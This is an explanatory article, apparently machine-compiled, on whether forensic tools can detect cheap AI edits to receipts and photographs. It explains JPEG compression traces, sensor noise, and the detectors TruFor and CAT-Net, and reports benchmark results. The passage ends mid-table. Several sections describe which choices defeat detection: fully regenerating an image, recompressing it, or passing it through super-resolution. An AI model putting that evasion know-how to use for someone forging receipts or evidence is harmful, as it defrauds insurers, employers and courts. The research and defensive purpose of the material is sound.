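# Can forensic detection keep up with cheap generative edits to genuine photographs and documents?

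## What is a small generative edit, and what is a forensic tool asked to find?

Digital image forensics examines photographs, scans and other files for signs of how they were made and whether they have been changed since. For most of the field's history, people made these changes by hand in image editors. AI image models have added the generative edit, in which a model generates new content in part of a genuine photograph or document while the rest keeps its meaning.

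The simplest example of a small generative edit is a changed amount on a receipt. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of forged receipts and forms for testing detectors, made from scans and photographs of real ones. On one Indonesian receipt, an amount of 27,500.00 became 15,710.64, while the merchant's name, the date, the other lines and the grain of the paper stayed the same. The program that chose the new amounts raised about half of them and lowered the rest, though few forgers would want a lower amount. The altered box covers a median of 0.92% of the image across all 4,061 forgeries.

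Someone who wants a false receipt can also invent one entirely. Before AI, people generally used templates from dubious websites, as Gaetano reports in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026); now they can use an image model. Every pixel of an invented receipt is artificial, and the shop, items and sums may not be consistent with one another. An edited receipt records a real purchase at a real shop, and nearly all of the image is good evidence of authenticity, so the two need separate tests. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), a study of AI-made document images, treats them as different kinds of data because editing changes only the sensitive content and keeps the layout, the paper texture and the degradation that a camera adds. Scam AI, a company that sells detection and employs the corresponding author of *AIForge-Doc*, likewise lists 935 wholly synthetic receipts separately from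 its edited ones.

### What an edit costs

Wu and colleagues estimate that one edit costs about $0.01 and takes under a second. Both figures look a little low, and a few cents and a few seconds is a safer estimate. They made 89.6% of their forgeries with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which costs $0.039 per image according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image now ready for production with new aspect ratios*. A later budget model costs $0.034 and takes four seconds, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*, and the most expensive model in the same price list costs $0.134. Even at $0.039 each, a fraudster can make twenty-five attempts for less than a dollar and keep the best.

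The drop in the skill required matters at least as much. A few years ago, a convincing edit took expertise in software such as Adobe Photoshop and a lot of manual work, according to *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of edited photographs for testing forensic tools. The hard part of editing a document was matching the font and spacing and rebuilding the background behind the letters. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, notes that models now learn these details, which a forger could only approximate.

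Wu and colleagues tried seven models for making these edits and kept two. Four of the rejected models produced no acceptable forgery in 320 trials, which tested each model with twenty differently worded instructions on each of four images. Some drew the wrong digits, some blurred them, and one printed words from the instruction onto the receipt. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 was among the failures, but models improved quickly. Scam AI now also lists 3,066 document forgeries made with GPT-Image-2, the successor to GPT-Image-1.

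### Photographs, document images and native PDFs

Three kinds of file matter here, and they carry different evidence. A photograph records light from a scene through a lens and a sensor. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of images that circulated publicly as evidence for some claim, includes a case reported by the Chinese outlet Dazhong News. Someone submitted a photograph to show that a fire hazard was gone, but an edit had removed two parked vehicles from the otherwise real street scene.

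A document image, such as a receipt in *AIForge-Doc*, is a scan or photograph of paper. It also comes from a sensor, but its content is mostly flat background and sharp strokes of ink, and the part worth forging may be a few characters wide.

A native PDF has never been on paper. A bank's software, for example, writes a statement directly as a file of characters, fonts and page positions, and a viewer draws the page each time someone opens it. The file therefore has no camera or scanner noise to examine. A forger can change the characters inside the file, or turn the page into a picture, edit it and wrap it in a new PDF. The second method produces a document image that also lacks this noise. *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues) divides research on fake images into four largely separate fields: deepfakes, manipulated photographs, AI-generated images and tampered document images. All four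 analyze pixels, so they don't cover a native PDF until someone turns it into a picture.

### Spliced and fully regenerated edits

In inpainting, the older way to instruct a model, the user marks a region of the image, called the mask, and usually types what should appear there. Most current systems are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. They fill the masked region this way, using the surrounding pixels to match colour, lighting and lettering across the boundary.

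With prompt-based editing, the user uploads a file and writes "change the total to 85.00", and the model locates the total without a mask. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image models available by 1 October 2026, describes hosted services and downloadable models that accept such instructions, often over several rounds, so that a user can fix a flaw in the first attempt. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released on 8 September 2026, lets users confine a change to specified parts of an image (Foroudian, 2026, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 Enhances Visual Editing*).

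What the user sees on screen does not reveal how many pixels have changed. A diffusion model normally outputs a complete new picture, including the parts that nobody asked it to touch. Call the original image x, the model's output G, and the mask M, with the value 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it. There are then two files the user might keep:

- a spliced edit, M × G + (1 − M) × x, which takes the model's pixels inside the region and the original pixels everywhere else;
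- a fully regenerated edit, which is simply G.

The subject of a fully regenerated photograph looks the same as in the original at normal size. When Mareen and colleagues zoomed in, they found small differences far from the edit, in a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard.

*AIForge-Doc* made every forgery by splicing. Its program cropped out the number with a margin of at least 150 pixels, so that the model had neighbouring characters to match. It sent only this crop to the model and pasted back only the box that held the number, because a model that receives the whole document may alter other text or the background. Adobe's Firefly, when used inside Photoshop, also splices, and blends the border automatically. A person who uploads a receipt to a chat assistant and downloads the result will more typically get a fully regenerated file.

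Mareen and colleagues report that tools for marking altered regions can work on spliced photographs but struggle on fully regenerated ones, because regeneration destroys the traces the tools depend on. Full regeneration also makes "the altered region" ambiguous, since it changes pixels across the whole image even when only one object looks different. Test sets label only that object as altered.

### Altered, where, and by AI

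A claims handler wants to know whether anyone has changed the content that supports a claim since the camera or issuer made the file. Forgery localisation has the narrower task of showing where a change is, using a map of suspect pixels. A person can check this map. If it highlights the total on a receipt, the handler knows which figure to query with the shop. Synthetic-image detection gives the whole image a single score for how likely it is to be AI-made and doesn't show where any edit is.

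That score works well for an invented picture but poorly for a spliced receipt, because about 99% of the receipt is not AI-made. Wu, Zhou and colleagues left two detectors of this type out of their tests because the genuine pixels would have swamped the signal from the spliced number.

Checking for AI use is also a poor way to tell whether a file has been altered. Someone who changes a total by hand in Photoshop has forged the receipt without any AI, while many genuine photographs now involve AI. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Samsung and the University of Toronto, describes phones that apply generative models to digital zoom and night shots. The models run in the image processor, the hardware that turns sensor readings into a photograph. Usually they add only sharper edges or texture, but in the study's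 licence-plate example, the zoom turned the letters R and M into A and N and made an 8 look like a B.

Nobody tampered with that photograph, yet it shows the plate incorrectly. A warning that AI was involved is therefore somewhat useful, but it is not evidence of dishonesty. The same is true when a policyholder runs a dim picture of a burst pipe through an enhancement app. Mareen and colleagues note that synthetic-image detectors can flag genuine photographs that have passed through a generative model with their meaning intact.

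Test sets differ in what they count as a positive. Yu and colleagues instructed general-purpose AI models to count AI enhancement, along with generation and editing, but not ordinary cropping and compression. A model that flags an enhanced but truthful photograph is correct on that test, but in a claims office the same flag could start a fraud inquiry. A file can also mislead without any alteration, as when someone shares an untouched photograph with the wrong date.

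### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector gives each of twenty images, ten genuine and ten altered, a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more suspicion.

| Images | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Altered | 0.12, 0.22, 0.32, 0.42, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

A user needs a threshold to act on the scores. At 0.5 the tool flags six of the ten altered images, a recall of 0.6, and two of the ten genuine ones, a false positive rate of 0.2. Yu and colleagues combine the two in balanced accuracy, the average of the recall and the share of genuine images that are not flagged. Here it is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 would raise recall to 0.7 and the false positive rate to 0.3. At 0.82 the tool flags no genuine images but catches only three of the altered ones.

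AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random altered image scores above a random genuine one. The table allows 100 such pairs, and the altered image scores higher in 75 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. AUC is good for comparing detectors but can mislead a buyer. An insurer that must avoid accusing honest customers cares about the 0.82 row, where this detector misses seven forgeries in ten despite its respectable AUC. Some papers also report accuracy at the best threshold, which researchers can find only because they already know which images are altered.

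Small samples make all of these numbers unstable. With ten altered images, detecting one more raises recall by 0.1. Real test sets are larger, but the relevant part may still be small. Of the 600 AI-made or edited images in *WildAIGC-Bench*, only 20 are edits that Yu and colleagues could link to the original photograph.

Localisation needs its own measures. Suppose a forger changes 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, close to the proportion in *AIForge-Doc*, and the tool marks 150 pixels, 60 of them correctly. IoU, or intersection over union, divides the number of correctly marked pixels by the number that either the tool marked or the forger changed, which gives 60 / 190, or about 0.32. F1 divides twice the number of correctly marked pixels by the number the tool marked plus the number the forger changed, which gives 120 / 250, or 0.48. F1 is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1, so an F1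 from one paper can't be compared directly with an IoU from another.

Plain accuracy is useless at this scale, because a tool that marked nothing would still label 99% of the pixels correctly. Pixel-level AUC, which applies the same ranking to pixels instead of images, can also be misleadingly high. If 10% of the genuine pixels score above every altered pixel and the rest score below, the AUC is 0.9. But a map that covers all 100 altered pixels then also marks 990 genuine ones, and its IoU is 0.09.

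Any of these figures depends on the detector's training data. A zero-shot test uses a kind of edit absent from that data. *AIForge-Doc*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, does this by running published detectors without retraining them. For a general-purpose AI model, "zero-shot" usually means that the model received an instruction and no worked examples. Detectors tend to score much higher on the kind of data they were trained on, but a claims office seldom knows which tool a forger used, so the zero-shot figure is usually a better guide to how well a detector will work there.

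## How do forensic tools find an altered region, and what do generative edits do to the traces?

Most tools that locate an altered region compare one part of an image with the rest. A photograph passes through one lens, one sensor and usually one compression setting, and each leaves a faint statistical trace across the whole frame. When someone replaces part of the picture, the new part lacks these traces or carries different ones. The comparison doesn't require knowing what the picture shows or which program changed it. It fails when every part of the image was last processed the same way, as happens when a generative model regenerates the whole image.

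### Double compression in JPEG files

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by rounding. The software divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts the 64 brightness values in each block into 64 coefficients, which give the strength of 64 patterns ranging from smooth shading to fine detail. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. Larger steps make a smaller file and a worse picture. The file includes a table of the step sizes.

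An edited photograph has often gone through JPEG compression twice, first in the camera and again when the forger saved the edit. Suppose that, for one of JPEG's 64 patterns, the camera used a step of 5 and the editing program used a step of 3. The camera's save rounds the pattern's coefficient to a multiple of 5, and the second save rounds that to the nearest multiple of 3.

| Stage | Possible values | | | | | | |
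|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first save (step 5) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| After the second save (step 3) | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

In the genuine area, the values 3, 12, 18 and 27 never appear, and the same gaps recur every 15 units. A patch that has gone through only the second save has none of these gaps. A coefficient of 11.4 in the patch rounds straight to 12, but in the genuine area the camera rounds it to 10 and the second save then rounds it to 9. A tool can count how often each value occurs in each part of the image and look for a part without the gaps.

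*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule. When a file is compressed with step q1 and then with step q2, the pattern repeats every q1 / gcd(q1, q2) multiples of q2, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For steps of 5 and then 3, it repeats every five multiples. In the paper's example, a file goes from JPEG quality 70 to quality 90. For one coefficient, the step changes from 7 to 2, and four values in every seven stay empty.

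By the same rule, a second save sometimes leaves little evidence in the counts. If both saves use the same step, the period is 1 and the counts look like those of a single save. If the second step is larger, as with 3 followed by 5, no value stays empty. Some values draw on twice as many original values as others, but this is a much weaker sign than empty values.

A patch that a forger copies from another JPEG has also been saved twice, but it usually looks as if it had been saved only once. The patch's old 8-by-8 grid can sit in 64 positions relative to the new grid, and 63 of them are misaligned, which breaks the pattern of gaps. A generated patch normally has no earlier camera save.

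Small edits provide little evidence of this kind. Each block gives one value per pattern, so an altered price measuring 96 by 32 pixels gives only 48 values for each pattern, while the rest of the page gives thousands. Real files are also messier than the example, because cameras and editing programs round differently and opening a JPEG rounds the pixels again.

Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, CAT-Net (Compression Artifact Tracing Network), to recognise the patterns. Half of the network processes the pixels, and the other half processes the coefficients and the table of steps. Standard image networks handle coefficients badly because they treat every position alike, while a coefficient's meaning depends on its place in the block. CAT-Net instead turns the coefficients into 21 yes-or-no layers, one for each size from 0 to 20, and compares each coefficient with those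 at the same place in neighbouring blocks.

Before any training on forgeries, the coefficient half of the network was trained on about a million images to distinguish those saved once from those saved twice. It reached 93.9% accuracy on new images. Four networks that received only pixels scored 54.1%, the score a program would get by labelling every image as saved once, so they evidently couldn't detect a second save from pixels alone.

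### Sensor noise and learned fingerprints

The sensor leaves a mark too, because its pixels differ slightly in sensitivity to light. A pixel records roughly y = f × x + e, where x is the incoming light, f is the pixel's sensitivity, which is always close to 1, and e is other noise. The pattern of f values comes from tiny irregularities in the silicon, stays stable over time and appears in every picture the sensor takes.

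Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, used this pattern to test suspect regions. They first remove the scene with a denoising filter F, which leaves a residual n = p − F(p) for each picture p. Averaging the residuals of many pictures from one camera cancels the random noise and leaves an estimate P of the camera's pattern. They then measure how well the suspect region's residual matches the same region of P:

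ρ = Σ(n − n̄)(P − P̄) / √(Σ(n − n̄)² × Σ(P − P̄)²)

The sums run over the pixels in the region, and n̄ and P̄ are the averages of n and P over those pixels. The correlation is small but positive for a genuine region and near zero for a region from elsewhere.

Lukáš and colleagues made six forgeries, including an extra duck and a pasted car, and measured how well each suspect region matched the camera's noise pattern. They compared each region with 9,000 regions that lacked the pattern, and called it forged unless a region without the pattern had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching as well. The method identified all six forgeries, even after JPEG compression at quality 70. The test was small, the researchers picked the regions by hand, and the rule leans towards calling a region forged. Very dark, overexposed or finely textured areas also match poorly when nobody has altered them, and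 the researchers warn against treating a poor match there as evidence of tampering.

Estimating a camera's noise pattern is difficult in practice because it requires other photographs from the same camera. Lukáš and colleagues used 300 and recommended more than 50, while Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, puts the number for a reliable estimate at 10 to 20. A claims office usually has only a few pictures from a stranger's phone. A faint pattern is also hard to confirm in an area the size of a few digits, because chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√N over N independent pixels, which is 0.01 for 10,000 pixels but 0.05 for 400.

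*TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does not need the camera that took the photograph. One of its networks converts any photograph into a learned noise fingerprint, an image of the same size in which the scene mostly disappears and the marks of processing stand out. Guillaro and colleagues trained this network only on unaltered photographs, 24,757 of them from 1,475 camera models. They cut the photographs into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and trained the network to give two patches the same fingerprint if they shared a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and different fingerprints otherwise. They created the editing histories by applying 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes in brightness and contrast.

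Another network, trained on labelled forgeries, then uses the fingerprint and the ordinary image to give each pixel a suspicion value a between 0 and 1. Some genuine areas also look unusual, so TruFor predicts how reliable the suspicion value is at each pixel. The training target for this confidence is t = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a), where g is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for a genuine one. If a genuine pixel gets a suspicion value of 0.9, the target is 0.1, which trains the network to assign low confidence to similar areas. A final step combines the suspicion and confidence maps into one score for the whole image.

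Guillaro and colleagues also ran the parts separately on 1,000 edited photographs, using the most favourable threshold.

| Version of the tool | F1, original files | F1, after resizing and recompression |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint only | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Visible image only | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Both (TruFor) | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The fingerprint works very well on a clean file but adds almost nothing on a degraded one, where TruFor relies mainly on shapes, edges and textures in the visible picture. A tool that relies on these features may learn what kinds of things people edit, in addition to what an edit looks like.

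### Copies, shadows and lettering

Copy-move search looks for two nearly identical regions in one image. It detects grass copied from elsewhere in the picture to cover an object, and Lukáš and colleagues thought it could probably have caught the two of their six forgeries in which they had duplicated an animal. Generative edits draw new pixels, so they usually leave no second copy to find.

Physical checks test whether the scene is consistent. When one lamp or the sun lights a scene, a line from any point on a shadow through the point that casts it leads back to the light, so in a photograph all such lines should meet at one spot or run parallel. Shading on surfaces gives similar evidence, but according to Lukáš and colleagues, the shading method assumes fairly matte surfaces and can fail on a cloudy day or when the pasted object came from a picture with similar light. These checks use the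 visible content, so compression and regeneration don't remove the evidence. They could expose an edit that removed a parked vehicle but left its shadow, but they can't detect a changed digit on a receipt because the digit casts no shadow.

Documents offer typographic cues instead. Earlier tools compared the shapes of letters with the rest of the text, or checked whether a line of text was aligned with the lines around it. According to *Towards Robust Tampered Text Detection in Document Image* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), these tools work well only on clean documents such as flat scans. Edits are also harder to see in a document than in a photograph. An object pasted into a street scene may have a visible edge, but most documents have one background colour, and neighbouring characters share a font and size, so a digit copied from the next line fits almost perfectly.

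Qu and colleagues made DocTamper, a collection of 170,000 tampered contracts, invoices, receipts and other documents, and trained a detector on it. Their program made the forgeries by pasting one word over another of similar size and colour, or by erasing a word and printing a new one in a similar style. They call the second method "generation", but it used conventional image software and a matching font, not an AI image model.

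Like CAT-Net, the detector takes in both the pixels and the JPEG coefficients with their table of quantization steps. It looks for breaks in the 8-by-8 grid and changes in the distribution of the coefficients. Training began with lightly compressed images and gradually added heavier compression, because the network learned poorly when heavy compression was included from the start. Removing the half of the network that processes the coefficients lowered F1 from 0.79 to 0.67 on the main test set and from 0.82 to 0.62 on office documents from a different source. Much of the detector's ability to handle unfamiliar documents therefore comes from compression traces, which are easy to lose.

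### Why a splice keeps the contrast and a redraw removes it

In a spliced edit, the pixels outside the mask keep the camera's noise, the compression gaps and the block grid, while the pixels inside come from a model and lack these traces. Photoshop's blended border hides the seam but leaves the difference in noise. Methods that compare a region with its surroundings therefore have a difference to detect, at least until someone processes the file again.

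Full regeneration removes this contrast because most diffusion models don't work on pixels directly. An encoder compresses the image into a small grid of numbers, the diffusion steps change that grid, and a decoder produces a new picture from the result. In Stable Diffusion 2, an open model from 2022, the encoder reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. That leaves four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which can hold roughly what the block looks like, but not the sensitivity of its 64 individual pixels or the exact rounding of its coefficients. The decoder generates new fine detail across the whole picture, so the genuine and altered areas both end up with the decoder's texture.

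Mareen and colleagues measured how much generative edits change the area outside the mask, which is supposed to stay the same. They used PSNR, a measure of similarity in decibels on which higher means closer to the original. The area scored 27.1 for Stable Diffusion 2, 18.1 for its successor SDXL, and 32.5 for two models in the newer FLUX.1 family. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 11, 32 and 6 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The sensor's pattern usually changes a value by around 1%, or a level or two, so even the smallest of these errors is larger than the pattern's effect.

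Some everyday editors splice the generated patch into the original picture, while others return a redraw of all of it. Firefly in Photoshop splices, as do common inpainting programs built on Diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library. With Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, whether the original is pasted back depends on the surrounding program. SDXL changes the colours of the whole picture, so a pasted patch stands out badly, which gives its users a reason to keep the redraw.

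ChatGPT's image editor and the newer FLUX Kontext and FLUX.2 models work without a mask, so they have no record of which pixels to restore and probably redraw the whole image. Mareen and colleagues list them for future tests. A service could still splice the edited region into the original before returning the file. Anyone with both files can check by subtracting one from the other. If the edit was spliced in and the file saved without further compression, the difference outside the edit is exactly zero.

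A forger can also choose between splicing in an edited region and redrawing the whole document. Splicing, as in *AIForge-Doc*, prevents stray changes to the rest of the document but leaves the region's traces different from those around it. A full redraw destroys the old traces but risks stray changes elsewhere.

### What the TGIF2 tests found

*TGIF2* directly compares spliced and fully regenerated images. It starts from 3,124 Flickr photographs in MS-COCO, a public set of everyday scenes. Six models (Firefly, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, and FLUX.1 schnell, dev and Fill) replaced an object in each photograph with a generated one of the same kind, such as a real cat with a generated cat. Most of the models also redrew rectangles at random positions, with no instruction about what to put there. Mareen and colleagues kept both versions of each edit where possible, which gave 271,788 manipulated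 images in 19 groups.

They ran eight published localisation tools on the test portion without retraining them. Only CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion, which combines several forensic signals, found spliced edits at all well. The other five had average F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.18. The table gives average F1 scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Tool | Spliced, objects | Spliced, random areas | Spliced, all | Regenerated, objects | Regenerated, random areas | Regenerated, all |
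|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

CAT-Net's drop from 0.89 to 0.02 makes sense because it relies on compression history, which the redraw erases. TruFor keeps a little of its score, probably because it also uses the visible picture. Guillaro and colleagues had already said that TruFor cannot detect wholly generated images, and a fully redrawn image is close to being one.

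An insurer should expect worse results on spliced edits than these test scores suggest, for two reasons. Mareen and colleagues calculated F1 only on manipulated images, so it doesn't measure how often a tool marks part of an untouched photograph as altered. They also left out objects smaller than about 64 by 64 pixels, and the price on a receipt can be smaller than that.

Editing random rectangles as well as objects tests for object bias. If every edit replaced an object, a tool could score well by marking whatever stands out in the picture. CAT-Net scored slightly higher on random areas than on objects, so it was evidently finding traces. On spliced edits by FLUX.1 dev, TruFor fell from 0.73 on objects to 0.58 on random areas, and MMFusion fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Mareen and colleagues conclude that these two tools probably rely on objects and their outlines. Object bias can't fully explain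 TruFor's results, because on edits by Stable Diffusion 2 it scored higher on random areas (0.87) than on objects (0.83). TruFor may rely on objects mainly when the other traces are weak.

### Retraining on redrawn images

Mareen and colleagues then retrained TruFor and MMFusion on regenerated images from all five models that produce them. They left out CAT-Net because its training is much more complicated. Average F1 on regenerated edits rose from 0.14 to 0.75 for TruFor and from 0.13 to 0.74 for MMFusion. The old camera traces were gone, so the retrained tools must have learned some other difference within the redrawn image. One plausible difference is that the generative model creates the masked area from noise but reconstructs the rest from the encoded original.

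Retraining only on replaced objects brought the bias back. The retrained TruFor averaged 0.65 on objects and 0.50 on random areas across the five models. (These averages are calculated from its scores on the separate models, because the printed averages don't match those scores.) In one photograph, Stable Diffusion 2 had redrawn a random box that covered a sign in the background. The tool missed the box and marked a tennis racket that wasn't a target of the edit. No tennis rackets appeared among the edited objects in its training data, so it had learned to flag objects in general. Adding random areas to the training data raised the average on random areas to 0.78 without hurting performance on objects overall.

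The gains transferred poorly between models. The next table gives TruFor's F1 on regenerated object edits after retraining on different sets of images.

| Retrained on edits by | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| SDXL | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FLUX.1 (three versions) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
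| All five, objects and random areas | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A version trained on FLUX.1 edits scores 0.90 on FLUX.1 schnell and 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 2. A version trained on all five models still scores only 0.49 on Stable Diffusion 2, the oldest of the open models. That training also covers only models the researchers already had, and a forger can use another one.

It is unclear why FLUX.1 redraws are easier to localise after retraining. Mareen and colleagues found that edits were localised slightly better in individual images that scored higher for visual quality, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, although better pictures might be expected to hide edits better. Similarity to the original outside the mask correlated with localisation at only about 0.2 to 0.3, and neither measure explained the gap between the model families.

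Synthetic-image detection offers a partial substitute, because a regenerated file comes entirely from a model. Mareen and colleagues ran 17 synthetic-image detectors on the regenerated edits. Eleven had an AUC above 0.8 on Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL, but only four stayed above 0.8 on all the FLUX.1 groups. B-Free, one of the newest, scored 1.00 on object edits by both older models and between 0.85 and 0.88 on those by FLUX.1. PatchCraft had the best average, at 0.95. Mareen and colleagues reported no scores for spliced edits, because these detectors consistently miss them.

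### Recompression and super-resolution

The good scores on spliced edits depend on the file not being changed after the edit. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *TGIF*, the predecessor of *TGIF2*, saved the spliced images again in common formats. One JPEG save at quality 80, an ordinary setting, cut CAT-Net's F1 on Stable Diffusion 2 edits from 0.87 to 0.05. TruFor's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.32 on the same images and from 0.79 to 0.44 on Firefly edits. WEBP, a newer format that many websites use, reduced TruFor's scores more at the same quality number, to 0.24 and 0.29.

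A tool that reads JPEG histories may fail after a coarse final JPEG save because the save rounds the genuine area and the patch alike. The experiment did not isolate the cause, but when the last quantization step is larger than the first, no gaps remain in the values to tell the two areas apart. In Kwon and colleagues' example, the image is saved at quality 70 and then at quality 90, which leaves clear gaps. A forger who exports at high quality may therefore leave more evidence than one who exports at low quality.

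Whole-image detectors handled recompression of regenerated edits better. DIMD, the best one in the 2024 test, kept an AUC of 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 2 after the JPEG save at quality 80, but on SDXL its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.61 after WEBP compression at quality 60.

*TGIF2* also tested generative super-resolution, in which a model enlarges a picture and invents the missing detail. Mareen and colleagues enlarged each image by a factor of two or four with Real-ESRGAN, a popular open program, then shrank it back to its original size. As a control, they did the same with bicubic interpolation, a conventional method that calculates new pixels from their neighbours. The two treatments changed the pixels by similar amounts, with average PSNR values of 18.8 and 19.2.

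| Tool | F1, untreated splices | F1, after conventional resizing (4×) | F1, after Real-ESRGAN (4×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| TruFor | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

MMFusion dropped in the same way at twofold enlargement, from 0.69 to 0.18. The control did little harm, so the loss comes from the newly generated detail, not from resizing itself. Super-resolution, much like a full redraw, leaves one model's texture across both the genuine and altered areas of a spliced file.

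Some whole-image detectors also failed on the regenerated edits. PatchCraft, which had the best average before regeneration, fell from 0.95 to 0.48 at fourfold enlargement, no better than guessing. B-Free fell only from 0.92 to 0.84, and one detector trained on images from the open web improved from 0.65 to 0.83. Mareen and colleagues suggest that the detectors that held up rely on broader image features, while the others depend on fine pixel statistics that Real-ESRGAN replaces.

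People also use super-resolution for honest reasons, to sharpen an old photograph or enlarge a small one. These uses erase the same traces as a forger's use of it, so a lack of camera noise or compression history is not enough on its own to make a photograph suspicious.

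## How well do detectors catch edits to photographs?

Most edits in *TGIF2* came from image models released in 2024 or earlier, and the photographs showed everyday scenes. Newer studies use current editors, and one uses the kinds of photographs people submit as evidence.

### The CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus

*A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence in the Court System* (McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues) describes a collection of 1,505 images, made up of 720 genuine images and 785 fakes in three tiers. The genuine images and the source images for the edits come from public collections of surveillance video, dashcam video and consumer photographs.

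| Family | Tier 1: scene conditions | Tier 2: one element | Tier 3: wholly invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 117 | 102 | 45 | 264 |
| Dashcam | 112 | 98 | 45 | 255 |
| Consumer photographs | 120 | 101 | 45 | 266 |
| All | 349 | 301 | 135 | 785 |

Tier 1 fakes change the time of day, the weather, the lighting or the size of a crowd. Tier 2 fakes add, remove or change one thing that matters to a case, such as a person in a surveillance frame, the colour of a traffic light or the damage in a phone picture. Tier 3 fakes have no source photograph. Only Tier 2 consists of small edits, and it makes up 38% of the fakes.

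The generators were GPT Image 2, Gemini 3.1 with Nano Banana 2, and Firefly 5. McConvey and colleagues wrote 27 fixed prompts as a non-expert would. The editing prompts asked for a single change and told the model to keep everything else. The researchers also made a smaller "Hero set" by refining images by hand over several rounds in Photoshop and ChatGPT.

They then ran four public detectors at their default thresholds, without retraining.

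| Detector | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.674 | 46.9% | 22.4% |
| UnivFD | 0.643 | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| CNNSpot | 0.639 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DRCT | 0.621 | 23.8% | 14.1% |

D3, the best detector tested, flagged about 368 of the 785 fakes and 161 of the 720 genuine photographs. CNNSpot flagged about four images, two of them genuine, although its AUC almost matched UnivFD's. Its scores contain some information about which images are fake, but the default threshold discards nearly all of it.

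D3's AUC was 0.78 on consumer photographs, 0.69 on surveillance frames and 0.55 on dashcam stills. Video compression may have removed fine detail from the dashcam stills, but the surveillance frames also came from video, so compression probably doesn't fully explain the difference. D3's recall ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 depending on the generator, but its overall recall was 0.47, so either most of the images came from the generator that was hardest to detect or the Hero set lowered the average.

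D3 missed all of the hand-refined Photoshop edits in the Hero set, giving them extremely low scores, down to 0.04. McConvey and colleagues don't give the size of the set, so the result shows that a patient forger can beat the detector but not how often.

All four detectors are designed to detect synthetic images, so the results are weak evidence about localisation tools such as TruFor and CAT-Net. McConvey and colleagues attribute the poor scores to training on wholly synthetic pictures, which transfers badly to local edits. That is plausible, but they don't report scores by tier, so readers can't check whether Tier 2 was harder than Tier 3. If GPT Image 2 and Gemini redrew the whole picture for each edit, as chat-based editors probably do, the detectors were examining entirely synthetic images and still did badly.

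### Localisation tools on current editors

Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, tested nine public tools for locating edits, including TruFor and CAT-Net, without retraining them. They edited 6,500 photographs with four open models that accept written instructions: Qwen-Image-Edit, FireRed-Image-Edit, LongCat-Image-Edit and FLUX.2-dev. Each model replaced the same object twice, once with something ordinary and once with something impossible or out of place. For example, one instruction might ask for a normal cat and the other for a cat with an extra head.

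They also collected 500 unedited photographs that look odd because of perspective or viewpoint, to see how often the tools raise false alarms. The table shows five of the nine tools, with IoU scores averaged over the four editors and three photograph collections.

| Tool | IoU, ordinary replacement | IoU, odd replacement | Unedited odd photographs with any pixel marked | Average area marked in them |
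|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMAE | 0.214 | 0.240 | 99.6% | 11.5% |
| ObjectFormer | 0.168 | 0.205 | 94.0% | 12.0% |
| ForgeryTalker | 0.153 | 0.194 | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| TruFor | 0.085 | 0.115 | 46.6% | 1.8% |
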